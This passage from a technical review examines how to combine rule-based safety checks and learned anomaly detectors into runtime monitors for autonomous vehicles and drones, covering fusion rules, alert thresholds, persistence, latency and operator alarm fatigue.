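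*AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a monitor for an autonomous shuttle that would add a learned anomaly score to a score for broken rules. The simulated experiment tested only the learned part, an LSTM trained on labelled examples. The LSTM identified 98.6% of the frames in which the shuttle's position estimate was badly wrong, but only two of the 14 frames labelled as early warnings.

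The only recent test on a real car is a parking-lot trial by Aslam and colleagues. They tested their two monitors separately and did not measure recall. They plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads that will examine how the monitors interact.

Existing data may give a first answer sooner. To calculate the recall and false positive rate of a merged monitor, researchers need to count how often both checks fired, how often each fired alone and how often neither did, separately for safe and unsafe moments. Cheng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues have already run both kinds of check on the same simulated situations. If they kept the individual flags, they could count these combinations without simulating new drives.

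## How should the two flags be combined to balance misses and false alarms?

An OR merge alerts if either check fires, so it keeps every correct flag and every false positive from both. An AND merge alerts only if both fire, which removes false positives that only one check produces but also misses faults that only one check catches. The right choice depends on how often the checks fire together and how serious each kind of mistake is.

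### The limits of OR and AND

Let *r* be the recall of the rules, *d* the recall of the detector, and *b* the share of faulty moments on which both fire. Adding *r* and *d* counts the shared moments twice, so:

OR recall = *r* + *d* − *b*

AND recall = *b*

The overlap *b* can't be larger than the smaller recall. It can't be negative either, and if *r* and *d* add up to more than 100%, it must be at least the excess. These facts give limits for both merges:

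| Merge | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Recall if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | The larger of *r* and *d* | *r* + *d*, or 100% if less | 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) |
| AND | *r* + *d* − 1, or 0 if more | The smaller of *r* and *d* | *r* × *d* |

"Independent" means that, among faulty moments, the detector fires equally often whether or not a rule fires. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the formulas in the last column for any number of sensors. The table also gives false positive rates if *r* and *d* are the two checks' false positive rates.

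Suppose each check has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. An OR merge then has a recall of 80% to 100% and a false positive rate of 5% to 10%. An AND merge has a recall of 60% to 80% and a false positive rate of 0% to 5%. If the checks are independent in both faulty and normal moments, the OR merge has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 9.75%, and the AND merge has a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 0.25%.

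An OR merge works best when the two detectors catch different faults, which raises recall, and give false alarms at the same times, which lowers the false positive rate.

AND would have been a poor choice for RADD. On five of the six simulated drone faults, every row that the detectors flagged had also broken a rule, so an AND merge would have had the same recall as the detectors alone. Its average recall over the six faults would have been 49%, compared with 94% for OR, and it would have missed nearly all rows of the moderate wind and barometer faults. It would, however, have cut the false positive rate from 2% or 3% to below 1%.

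### Independence and the actuator fault

In RADD's actuator test, each check caught rows that the other missed. As shares of the 470 faulty rows, the results of Tan and colleagues compare with independence as follows:

| Case | Observed | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both fire | 24.25% | 18.0% |
| Rule only | 3.83% | 10.0% |
| Detector only | 40.00% | 46.2% |
| Neither fires | 31.92% | 25.7% |

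Merging the flags with OR gave a recall of 68.08%, below the 74.3% expected if the two checks were independent and close to the minimum of the possible range, 64.25% to 92.33%. The detectors flagged 86% of the rows that broke a rule and 56% of those that didn't.

A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what independence predicts, gives a value of 39. If the checks were independent, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. But the test treats 470 consecutive rows as separate observations. If only one row in ten provided new evidence, the value would be about 3.9, which is borderline. The checks were probably dependent, but one flight is too little data to show how strongly.

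Varying severity could produce this pattern even if the checks had nothing else in common. Suppose half of the faulty moments are severe, and each check catches 90% of the severe ones but only 10% of the mild ones. Each check then has an overall recall of 50%. If the checks are independent at each level of severity, both fire on 81% of severe moments and 1% of mild ones, or 41% overall. The OR merge therefore has a recall of 59%, rather than the 75% expected if the checks were independent overall. A similar shortfall is likely whenever faults range from obvious to barely noticeable.

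### Ranking the four cases by likelihood ratio

Combining flags with OR or AND does not account for how strongly each flag indicates a fault. A likelihood ratio measures that strength by dividing the probability of an observation under a fault by its probability in normal operation. A ratio of 10 is evidence of a fault, 1 is no evidence either way, and 0.1 is evidence of normal operation.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that among all tests with the same false positive rate, the one that alerts on the observations with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest recall. The likelihood ratio of a case is the recall gained per unit of false positive rate by including it in the alert. A designer should therefore include cases in descending order of this ratio until the limit on false positives is reached.

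The table below applies this to two of RADD's faults. It assumes the two checks' false positives on healthy flights did not overlap, which fits one of the two rates Tan and colleagues published for the pair.

| Case | Healthy rows | Actuator fault | Ratio | Barometer fault | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both fire | 0% | 24.25% | No upper limit | 2.5% | No upper limit |
| Detector only | 0.58% | 40.00% | 68 | 0% | 0 |
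| Rule only | 2.34% | 3.83% | 1.6 | 97.5% | 42 |
| Neither fires | 97.08% | 31.92% | 0.33 | 0% | 0 |

A flag from the detector alone is strong evidence of the actuator fault but no evidence of the barometer fault, which always broke a rule. A flag from the rules alone is strong evidence of the barometer fault but gives almost no information about the actuators.

The best way to combine the flags depends on the fault. For the actuator fault, alerting whenever the detectors fire gives a recall of 64% with a false positive rate of 0.58%. Also alerting when only the rules raise a flag increases recall by just four percentage points and makes false positives five times as common. For the barometer fault, the same change raises recall from 2.5% to 100%.

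The type of fault is not known in advance, so the monitor's likelihood ratio for "some fault" is the average of the ratios for the individual faults, weighted by how common each one is. If these two faults are equally common, the ratio is 34 for a detector-only flag and about 22 for a rule-only flag. Both are worth acting on, which is a good argument for OR. If 99 out of 100 faults are actuator faults, the ratio for a rule-only flag falls to 2.

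The ratios are unreliable because they are based on about 171 healthy rows, of which the detectors flagged one. Even if the rows were independent, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.015% to 3.2%. The ratio of 68 could therefore be as low as 12 or as high as 2,700.

Moving one row also changes the ranking. If the other published rate is correct, the detectors' single false positive fell on a row that also broke a rule. Two flags would then have a ratio of 41 for the actuator fault but only 4 for the barometer fault. A rule-only flag would have a ratio of 56 for the barometer fault, making it stronger evidence of that fault than two flags.

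### Combining separate error rates

Designers often know how each check performs but have not counted how often the two fire together. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived a merging formula for this situation. Each check contributes one number, which depends on whether it fires:

if it fires: log(recall / false positive rate)

if it does not fire: log((1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate))

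The monitor adds these numbers and alerts if the total exceeds a threshold. The formula gives more weight to reliable checks and counts the absence of a flag as evidence. If a check has no valid result, the monitor can leave out its term. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applied the same method to alarms for infection in newborn babies.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. For the actuator fault, a rule flag has a ratio of 28.08/2.34, or 12, and no rule flag has a ratio of 0.74. A detector flag has a ratio of 110, and its absence has a ratio of 0.36. Multiplying these gives:

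| Case | Chair–Varshney ratio | Ratio from counting the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both fire | 1,319 | No upper limit, or 41 with one overlapping row |
| Detector only | 81 | 68 |
| Rule only | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Neither fires | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The formula is optimal only if the checks are independent, both during faults and in normal operation. Here it makes a rule-only flag look almost three times as informative as it was. The overestimate could be larger when both checks fire. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the formula counts the same evidence twice, and 1,319 is far too high.

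*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extended the formula to dependent checks by adding their correlations. With only two checks, counting the four cases directly is simpler and captures the same information. For faulty moments, the shares of the four cases add up to 100%, so only three are independent, and these correspond to two recalls and one correlation. With ten checks, there would be 1,023 independent shares, so direct counting would need far more data.

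There are also few sensible ways to merge two flags. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that when checks are independent, the best merge never cancels an alert because of an extra flag. Only six merges of two flags meet this condition: always alert, never alert, follow the rules, follow the detector, OR and AND. With four flags, 168 merges do. For a monitor with two flags, the weights in the Chair–Varshney formula are therefore only a way to choose among these six options.

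### Setting the alert threshold

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator. They compared it to deciding how many judges must vote to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger of releasing someone guilty. For a vehicle, the balance likewise depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a miss.

Suppose that a share *p* of all moments are faulty, a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. If the flags leave a probability *q* that the current moment is faulty, staying silent costs *qM* on average and alerting costs (1 − *q*)*F*. Choosing the cheaper option, as Elkan (2001) recommends in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, means alerting when *qM* is larger. By Bayes' theorem, the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) equal the original odds *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The monitor should therefore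 alert when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

If one moment in 10,000 is faulty, the first factor is about 10,000. The best merge for each of the two RADD faults then depends on the cost of a miss, again assuming that the false positives do not overlap:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ratio needed | Actuator fault | Barometer fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | AND | AND |
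| 1,000 | 10 | Follow the detector | Follow the rules |
| 10,000 | 1 | OR | Follow the rules |

If the two faults are equally common and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the ratios are 34 and 22 for the two flags when each is raised alone. Both exceed 10, so it is best to combine the flags with OR, which triggers an alarm when either flag is raised.

When faults are this rare, most alerts will be false alarms even if alerting is the right decision. With a likelihood ratio of 68, a detector-only flag raises the probability of an actuator fault from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so only one such alert in 150 would be real. Alerting is still worthwhile if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But an operator who receives 149 false alerts for every real one may stop paying attention, and any estimate of the harm from a false alarm should include that.

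Because *F* depends on the response, each response needs its own threshold. The same pair of flags could justify a recording but not an emergency stop.

The version of the formula in *A Game-Theoretic Approach* also includes the costs of correct decisions. It replaces *M* with the cost of a missed fault minus the cost of a detected one. If the fallback prevents only half of the harm, this difference halves and the threshold doubles. A designer who assumes every correct alert prevents an accident will therefore set the threshold too low.

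These drawbacks apply to single moments. If a fault lasts for hundreds of rows, the monitor can catch it on any of them, so missing it on one row may matter very little.

### Merging scores instead of flags

A flag doesn't show how close the decision was. A car that misses its minimum following distance by a centimetre produces the same flag as one that misses it by 20 metres, and a detector score just below its threshold is treated the same as an ordinary one. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), merging scores usually detects more than merging yes-or-no decisions but requires sending more data. The extra data matters for battery-powered sensors with weak radio links, but much less for two programs on the same onboard computer.

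Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that a few additional bits about the quality of each decision made the merged result comparable to a test on all the original data. RADD's detectors already provide this kind of information as a vote count from zero to five, but RADD reduces the count to a yes or no, which treats two votes the same as none.

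Robustness in metres and an autoencoder's reconstruction error have different units, so the monitor must calibrate them before combining them. It can replace each score with the share of normal moments with a score at least as extreme. Suppose each check fires at the most extreme 1%, and a car's following distance and detector score are both at the most extreme 3%. Neither check fires. The product of the two shares is 0.0009. If the scores are independent in normal operation, the probability of a product of *x* or less is *x*(1 − ln *x*), which here is 0.7%. A merged check with a 1% limit would therefore alert, but an OR merge would not.

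The same method can miss a serious violation. If the following distance is in the most extreme 0.5% of values and the detector score is an ordinary one, in the most extreme 60%, the product is 0.003 and the combined probability is 2%. The combined check then doesn't trigger an alert, although the rule alone would have. This is another reason to let a mandatory rule trigger an alert by itself.

This calibration shows how rare a score is in normal operation but not how common it is during faults. To convert scores into likelihood ratios, designers also need examples of faults. They can also choose weights by judgement, but Abdelkader and colleagues warn that such weights need testing under the system's operating conditions.

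Another option is to let one check change the threshold of the other. For example, the detector might need a score of 9 to trigger an alert by itself, but only 6 if the vehicle has broken a minor rule. Viswanathan and Varshney show that for two sensors, the best arrangement of this kind always performs at least as well as the best way of merging two separate flags.

### Splitting a false-alarm budget

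A designer who combines the flags with OR still has to set each check's threshold. If the merged false positive rate must not exceed 2%, the simplest method is to choose thresholds so that the two checks' individual rates add up to 2%. The limit then holds however much their false positives overlap. If the designer instead measures the merged rate on recordings of normal driving, any overlap allows more sensitive thresholds within the same limit.

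An even split is not necessarily best. The simulated intersection results of Cheng and colleagues set these limits on OR merges of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and SelfOracle at different thresholds:

| RSS target | SelfOracle target | Merged false positive rate, at most | Merged recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 52.5% to 79.4% |
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 52.5% to 62.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 6% | 26.9% to 50.4% |
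| 1% | 1% | 2% | 23.5% to 33.8% |

The second and third rows have the same total budget, but giving most of it to SelfOracle gives higher recall however much the checks overlap. That split's worst possible recall, 52.5%, is higher than the best possible recall of the opposite split.

For the first row, the merged recall would be 65% if the two checks were independent. The published precision and frame counts imply that the actual false positive rates were about 4.4% for RSS and 5.1% for SelfOracle, so the merged rate would be between 5.1% and 9.5%. Between 35% and 60% of the merged flags would be correct. That share would be far lower in ordinary driving, where collisions are much rarer, because nearly 9% of the frames in these test drives preceded a collision.

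A fair comparison also includes a single check that uses the whole false-alarm budget. SelfOracle could reach a 2% false positive rate by using its strict threshold for a random three-quarters of frames and its loose one for the rest. Its recall would be 0.75 × 23.5% + 0.25 × 52.5%, or 30.8%, and a single threshold in between might do better. The pair in the last row would beat this only if RSS added more than 7.3 points to SelfOracle's 23.5%. RSS's own recall at that setting is only 10.3%, so SelfOracle would have to have missed at least 70% of the unsafe frames that RSS caught. The published results don't show whether it did, so the combined monitor might be worse than SelfOracle alone with a looser threshold.

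Any comparison of ways to combine the two flags has to consider both thresholds together. Viswanathan and Varshney explain that the best setting for each sensor depends on the setting of the other. A team that tunes its rules and its detector separately, then combines them, will probably have more misses than necessary at the same false-alarm rate.

### When faults are too rare to fit weights

Weighted merging needs the recall of each check, which is hard to estimate because serious faults are rare and many have never happened. A simple alternative is OR, which uses no weights. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) notes that engineers often merge decisions by counting them, partly because this requires no knowledge of the system. With two checks, counting means raising an alarm either when at least one check flags a fault (OR) or only when both do (AND).

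A few recorded faults can be enough to decide how to respond to a flag, but not how to respond to its absence. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate caught seven of ten recorded faults. Its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so a flag is between 35 and 93 times as likely during a fault as during normal operation. If the alert threshold for this likelihood ratio is 10, a flag raises an alert throughout that range. The false positive rate matters more, because a tenfold error in it changes the ratio tenfold, but engineers can measure it with plenty of normal data. When there is no flag, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.66, so ten faults are too few to decide how much this should lower the estimated probability of a fault.

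Another method, described in *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems*, estimates the rates without labels by comparing each detector with the merged decision of all the others. This is risky with only two checks, because each would be compared only with the other. During RADD's barometer fault, the rules were right in every row, but the detectors raised no flag in 97.5% of them. The method could treat those correct rule flags as false alarms and give the rules less weight.

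OR avoids these problems, but it still needs data. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that a counting rule requires statistical information or validation data to meet a chosen false positive rate. OR also treats a flag from either check as worth an alert, which may be wrong. RADD's local outlier factor flagged 99.6% of the actuator rows and 87% of healthy rows, so its flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Combining it with the rules by OR would have produced alerts on at least 87% of healthy rows. The absence of a flag was much more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.03, but OR cannot use that information.

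Engineers cannot measure recall or fit weights for faults that nobody has anticipated. Combining the two flags with OR is then a sensible default if each check rarely fires in normal operation. Engineers can measure each check's false positive rate, and the combined rate, without recording any faults.

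## How do repeated flags become one timely alert?

A false positive rate that looks small for a single check can produce hundreds of flags an hour. If a monitor ran ten checks a second and had the 2.33% rate measured for RADD, it would raise about 839 flags from the 36,000 checks in an hour of normal driving, or one every four seconds. An operator watching seven such vehicles would get nearly 5,900 flags an hour. The monitor therefore has to collect more evidence before it alerts anyone, but this takes time that the vehicle may need to react.

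### Requiring flags to persist

One option is to alert only after several flags in a row. If false positives were independent from one moment to the next, the probability of three in a row would be 0.0233³, or about 1 in 79,000, and the operator would get one false alert roughly every two hours.

False positives are rarely independent, because their causes, such as a gust of wind or a dirty lens, usually last longer than a tenth of a second. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another, the 839 flags form about 420 runs. A quarter of those runs reach three flags, so the operator gets about 105 false alerts an hour.

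On RADD's simulated drones, Tan and colleagues found that the false positives were mostly isolated rows, and they suggest removing them by alerting only after a sustained sequence of flags. This is encouraging, but the healthy log seems to have contained only four or five false positives. The result also depends on how often the monitor takes readings, because a half-second disturbance fills one row at two readings per second but five rows at ten.

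If a monitor requires consecutive flags, one missed flag restarts the count. A monitor can instead require *k* flags among the last *n* readings. RADD has a setting of this kind, which triggers an alert only when the share of anomalous readings in a sliding window exceeds a threshold. Operators can choose the threshold to suit the drone and its mission. Tan and colleagues calculated their published error rates separately for each row of data, so the effect of this setting on missed faults and false alerts is unknown.

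A third option is a cumulative sum, which can also take account of how unusual each reading is. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses one to monitor the camera images of a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. At each step, the monitor updates a total *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *M* − *δ*)

Here *M* measures how unusual the input is, and *δ* is a fixed amount that keeps the total *S* near zero in normal driving. The monitor alerts when *S* exceeds a threshold, then usually resets it to zero. Either a long series of slightly unusual inputs or a single extreme one can trigger an alert.

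When a fault persists, combining rules with anomaly detection can trigger an alert sooner. In RADD's actuator test, the rules alone flagged 28% of the rows and the combination flagged 68%. If each row were independent, the rules would take 61 rows on average to produce three consecutive flags, and the combination would take about seven. At ten rows per second, that is 6.1 seconds versus 0.7. These figures are rough because real flags tend to cluster.

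### Merging before or after smoothing

With two checks, the designer also has to decide whether to merge the flags first or to apply the persistence requirement to each check separately. The order can change the result, as in this invented sequence, where 1 is a flag:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
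| Detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR merge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cumulative sum of the OR merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The cumulative sum adds 1 for each flag and subtracts 0.5 at every step, without going below zero. The table leaves out the reset so that the whole sequence is visible. The first alert comes at these steps:

| Requirement | Smooth each check, then OR | OR, then smooth |
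| --- | --- | --- |
| Three flags in a row | Never | Step 7 |
| Three of the last five | Step 9 | Step 6 |
| Cumulative sum above 1.2 | Never | Step 7 |

With the same requirement, merging first with OR always alerts at least as early as smoothing first, because the merged sequence contains every flag from each check. With AND, smoothing first alerts at least as early. Both checks flag together only at step 9, so merging first with AND never produces the three flags needed for an alert. Smoothing first does produce an alert, because each check separately has flags in three of the last five steps at step 9.

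Merging first with OR suits a fault that shows up differently from moment to moment, such as a drone that is unstable in some readings and outside its permitted range in others. But it can also combine unrelated flags into a false alert. If RADD's two checks had false positives at different moments, and each moment were independent, requiring three flags in a row would give about 0.9 false alerts an hour if applied after merging and 0.45 if applied to each check separately. Smoothing each check first also lets the designer give each one its own window.

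### What persistence costs in missed collisions

Cheng and colleagues measured how many simulated collisions their monitors still caught when the monitors needed more warnings in a row. On the highway, with a 5% false positive target, the unsupervised detector SelfOracle caught 97.3% of the unsafe runs when one warning was enough, but only 12.0% when it needed ten in a row. The detection rate of FusionMonitor, which was trained on labelled collisions, fell from 81.3% to 34.7%.

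SelfOracle's 97.3% is much less impressive than it looks. The highway test had 1,475 unsafe frames from 25 collisions, or 59 frames in the three seconds before each one. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of these frames in 95% of the collisions. Ten warnings in a row would almost never happen by chance, so the results at that setting are better evidence of how well the monitors work. At the intersection, when ten consecutive warnings were required, FusionMonitor caught 72.1% of the unsafe runs and SelfOracle caught 44.2%, while neither of the two rule-based checks caught more than 1.1%.

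The frame counts also imply about 20 frames per second, so ten warnings in a row take only half a second. Even so, requiring ten in a row made SelfOracle miss most highway collisions. The experiment doesn't show how many false alerts the requirement would prevent, because Cheng and colleagues counted a safe run as a false alarm after any single warning.

They also measured the average time between the warning and the collision, requiring three warnings in a row at the 5% target:

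| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision | 1.22 s | 1.31 s |
| SelfOracle | 1.10 s | 1.67 s |
| FusionMonitor | 2.31 s | 2.48 s |

These averages include only the collisions that each monitor caught. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it gets the warning slows by about 18 metres per second in 2.31 seconds, but by only about 9 in 1.10 seconds. Neither warning would give a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway enough time to stop, though the earlier one would make a crash much less severe.

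### Computing time

The monitor's calculations add to the delay. RADD takes 1.3 seconds to analyse each reading, nearly all of it for OPTICS, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 39 metres in that time. If RADD required three flags in a row and analysed the readings one after another, the car would cover 117 metres before the alert. Without OPTICS, each reading would take about 0.05 seconds, during which the car would cover 1.5 metres.

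Tan and colleagues consider this speed acceptable for drones partly because a falling drone takes time to reach the ground, but that time depends on its altitude. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses all power below about 8 metres hits the ground before the first result is ready.

FusionMonitor's calculation takes 6.26 milliseconds, during which the same car moves 19 centimetres. Requiring ten warnings adds far more delay. However, Cheng and colleagues measured the calculation time on a server processor, and a car's computer may be slower and busy with other tasks.

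*ECoLAD* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) tested how ten anomaly detectors perform with less computing power. Each detector ran at four levels, from full size with no limit on processor use down to a reduced version on a single processor thread. One dataset recorded 19 signals from a real vehicle, and another came from computer servers.

Some detectors became slower and others less accurate. On the vehicle data, a neural network called TimesNet slowed from 11,164 to 1,751 readings per second. The local outlier factor stayed fast, but its area under the precision-recall curve on the server data fell from 0.145 to 0.073. A much simpler method, which divides each signal's range into bins and flags values in rarely used ones, processed more than two million vehicle readings per second at the lowest level. It was the most accurate method on the vehicle data at every level, although its score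 was low and fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

All ten detectors exceeded the team's reference speed of 500 readings per second, even at their slowest. But the tests ran on a fast Apple laptop, and TimesNet would fall below that speed on a vehicle processor a quarter as fast. Average speed can also hide an occasional slow reading, which matters when the monitor has to meet a deadline every time.

### Matching flags in time

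The timestamps recommended earlier for spotting stale results also let the monitor match flags from a fast check with those from a slow one. Suppose a fault lasts one second and both a rule and a detector catch it, but the detector's result arrives 1.3 seconds late, after the rule has stopped firing. If the monitor merged flags by arrival time, an AND merge would miss the fault and an OR merge could report it twice.

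For an AND merge, the monitor can store each rule flag until the detector has analysed the same reading. For an OR merge, it can alert as soon as the rule fires and add the detector's result to that alert later. Defining windows in seconds rather than in number of results also helps, because five results cover half a second for a rule that runs ten times per second but 6.5 seconds for a detector that takes 1.3 seconds per reading.

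### Rules that should not wait

For urgent hazards, even a short wait can be dangerous. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds needed a gap of 43 metres. If the monitor waits another half-second for more flags, the response time doubles and the required gap rises to 63 metres.

An Uber test car in autonomous mode used a deliberate delay of this kind when it hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The safety driver received no alert when the delay began,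 and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay.

Removing the delay might not have prevented the crash. The software was designed not to brake hard when the hardest braking it was allowed could not prevent a collision, so without the delay it would only have sounded the alert and begun slowing gradually a second earlier. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as allowed in such cases to reduce the impact.

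The car had also lost time before it recognised the emergency. Its sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the software never predicted her path correctly. A monitor could fail in a similar way if it restarted its count of flags whenever the reason for a flag changed, for example from a broken distance rule to an unusual detector score. Keeping one count for all flags about the same object or part of the vehicle would be safer.

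A few urgent rules should therefore bypass the persistence requirement. They need very low false positive rates, because at ten checks per second even a rate of 0.01% produces 3.6 false alerts an hour. The vehicle could also brake lightly at first, then brake harder or release the brakes depending on the next readings a tenth of a second later.

### Grouping flags into one event

A persistence requirement delays the first alert but doesn't prevent repeated ones. If a sensor fails for a minute, a monitor that runs ten times per second could produce almost 600 alerts for one fault. The monitor should open an event when the flags first meet the requirement, add later flags to that event, and close it after a quiet period, such as two seconds without a flag. The operator then gets one alert, and another only if the situation gets worse or a different problem appears. A quiet period that is too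 short splits an intermittent fault into many events, and one that is too long can combine separate faults.

One cause can also affect many vehicles at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo responded to the backlog of confirmation requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so they could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. A control centre could group alerts from nearby vehicles and show the operator their likely common cause.

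### How people respond to false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that engineers often set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, so people may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, studied the effect with 110 people in a driving simulator. Some received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. By the third warning, drivers who had received only true warnings took 14.2 seconds to move over after the vehicle became visible, while those who had received at least one false warning took 18.3 seconds. Lost trust may not explain all of the difference, because drivers became faster with each real encounter and a false warning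 gave them one fewer encounter to practise on.

Two earlier studies cited by Weibull and colleagues found that false alarms did not change drivers' behaviour as long as most alarms were real. Real faults are so rare that most of a runtime monitor's alarms may be false. The evidence is also mixed, since participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

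These experiments tested drivers, who can look at the road themselves. A remote operator has less information and may be watching several vehicles. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) asked 24 people to monitor between three and nine simulated cars and call for help when one became stuck. When a car requested help, participants called for it 92% of the time, so they relied heavily on the car's reports. A false request would probably have led to an unnecessary intervention, but the experiment did not test this.

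The cars also displayed an amber border after standing still for ten seconds, which usually meant the stop was temporary. When the researchers left out the border, participants called for help more often, whether or not the car needed it. Fewer alerts therefore don't always lead to fewer interventions, because an operator may take the absence of an expected message as a sign of trouble. The researchers removed the border only for the last event on one car in each trial, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the difference.

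In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the same researchers report that participants did best with five to seven cars and tended to intervene unnecessarily with only three. Some companies propose one operator for more than 30 vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*. If each vehicle produced one false alert every two hours, as in the example with independent false positives, that operator would get at least 15 an hour. At 105 per vehicle, as in the example with clustered false positives, the total would exceed 3,000.

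## Can rules and learned models be joined before the final decision?

The methods described so far all combine the results of two separately built checks. Engineers can also join rules and learned models earlier, by using data to set a rule's thresholds, using a rule to guide a neural network's training, feeding rule results into a learned model, or looking for the fault that best explains the results of many tests. Most of these methods need labelled examples of faults, so their learned part is not unsupervised. Several also remove the guarantee of an alert when a rule is violated.

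### Learning a rule's thresholds

Experts often know what form a rule should take but not where its limits should be. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) wrote six temporal-logic rules for a car following another and left the limits blank. One rule predicts a collision hazard if the headway time is below a limit *β*, the car is faster than the one ahead, the difference is growing, and the car is not slowing down. Headway time is the gap divided by the car's own speed, so a 45-metre gap at 20 metres per second is 2.25 seconds.

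To find *β*, the team injected faults into simulated drives and kept the drives that ended in a hazard. For each one they calculated the margin *r*, which for this rule is *β* minus the headway time. They then chose the limit with the lowest average loss:

loss = e^(−*r*) + *r* − 1 / (*r* + e^(−2*r*))

A hazardous drive adds a loss of about 5.4 if *β* is 2 seconds too low to catch it, but only 1.6 if *β* is 2 seconds higher than necessary. The loss is lowest at a margin of about a quarter of a second, so the method tends to learn limits just wide enough to catch the hazardous drives. The learned limits on headway time were between 2 and 3 seconds.

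The driving experiment used OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in a simulator. The car followed another vehicle in four scenarios, including one where the lead vehicle slowed to a stop. The team ran 4,800 simulations of 30 seconds each and injected one fault per run, for example by freezing a value in the control software. About 40% of the runs led to a hazard, either a collision or an unnecessary stop with more than 100 metres of clear road ahead.

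| Monitor | Trained on labelled hazards | False positive rate | Hazardous samples missed | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle model with a hard-braking alert | No | 1% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Rules, untuned limits | No | 29% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Rules, learned limits | Yes | Below 1% | 5% | 0.97 |
| Simple neural network | Yes | 1% | 11% | 0.93 |
| Simple network with rule penalty | Yes | 1% | 19% | 0.88 |
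| LSTM | Yes | 1% | Below 1% | 0.99 |
| LSTM with rule penalty | Yes | 3% | 0% | 0.95 |

The paper's abstract reports an F1 score up to 4.7 times higher than the baselines. That figure comes from comparing 0.97 with 0.17, the score of a monitor that missed nine-tenths of the hazards. Comparing the two sets of rules is more useful because they differ only in their limits. Learning the limits cut the false positive rate from 29% to below 1% and more than halved missed hazards.

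The LSTM did slightly better without any rules. The tuned rules run much faster, at 2.6 microseconds per check compared with 18.2 milliseconds, and an engineer can see which rule fired. But the training and test runs shared the same four scenarios and the same kinds of fault, so a score of 0.97 doesn't show how the rules would handle unfamiliar situations. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the sensor data was correct.

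They then simulated an attacker who knew the rules and their limits and interfered with the car only while no rule applied. None of these attacks caused a hazard, so the six rules seem to cover the ways the car could reach a hazard in these scenarios. Some attacks succeeded when the researchers lowered the headway limits, but none did with limits above one second.

Engineers can also learn limits from normal data alone, but the resulting monitor can miss more hazards. Zhou and colleagues tested this only on a simulated artificial pancreas, a system that controls an insulin pump. Their monitor missed 27% of hazardous cases when it learned limits from fault-free data, compared with 2% when the data included faults.

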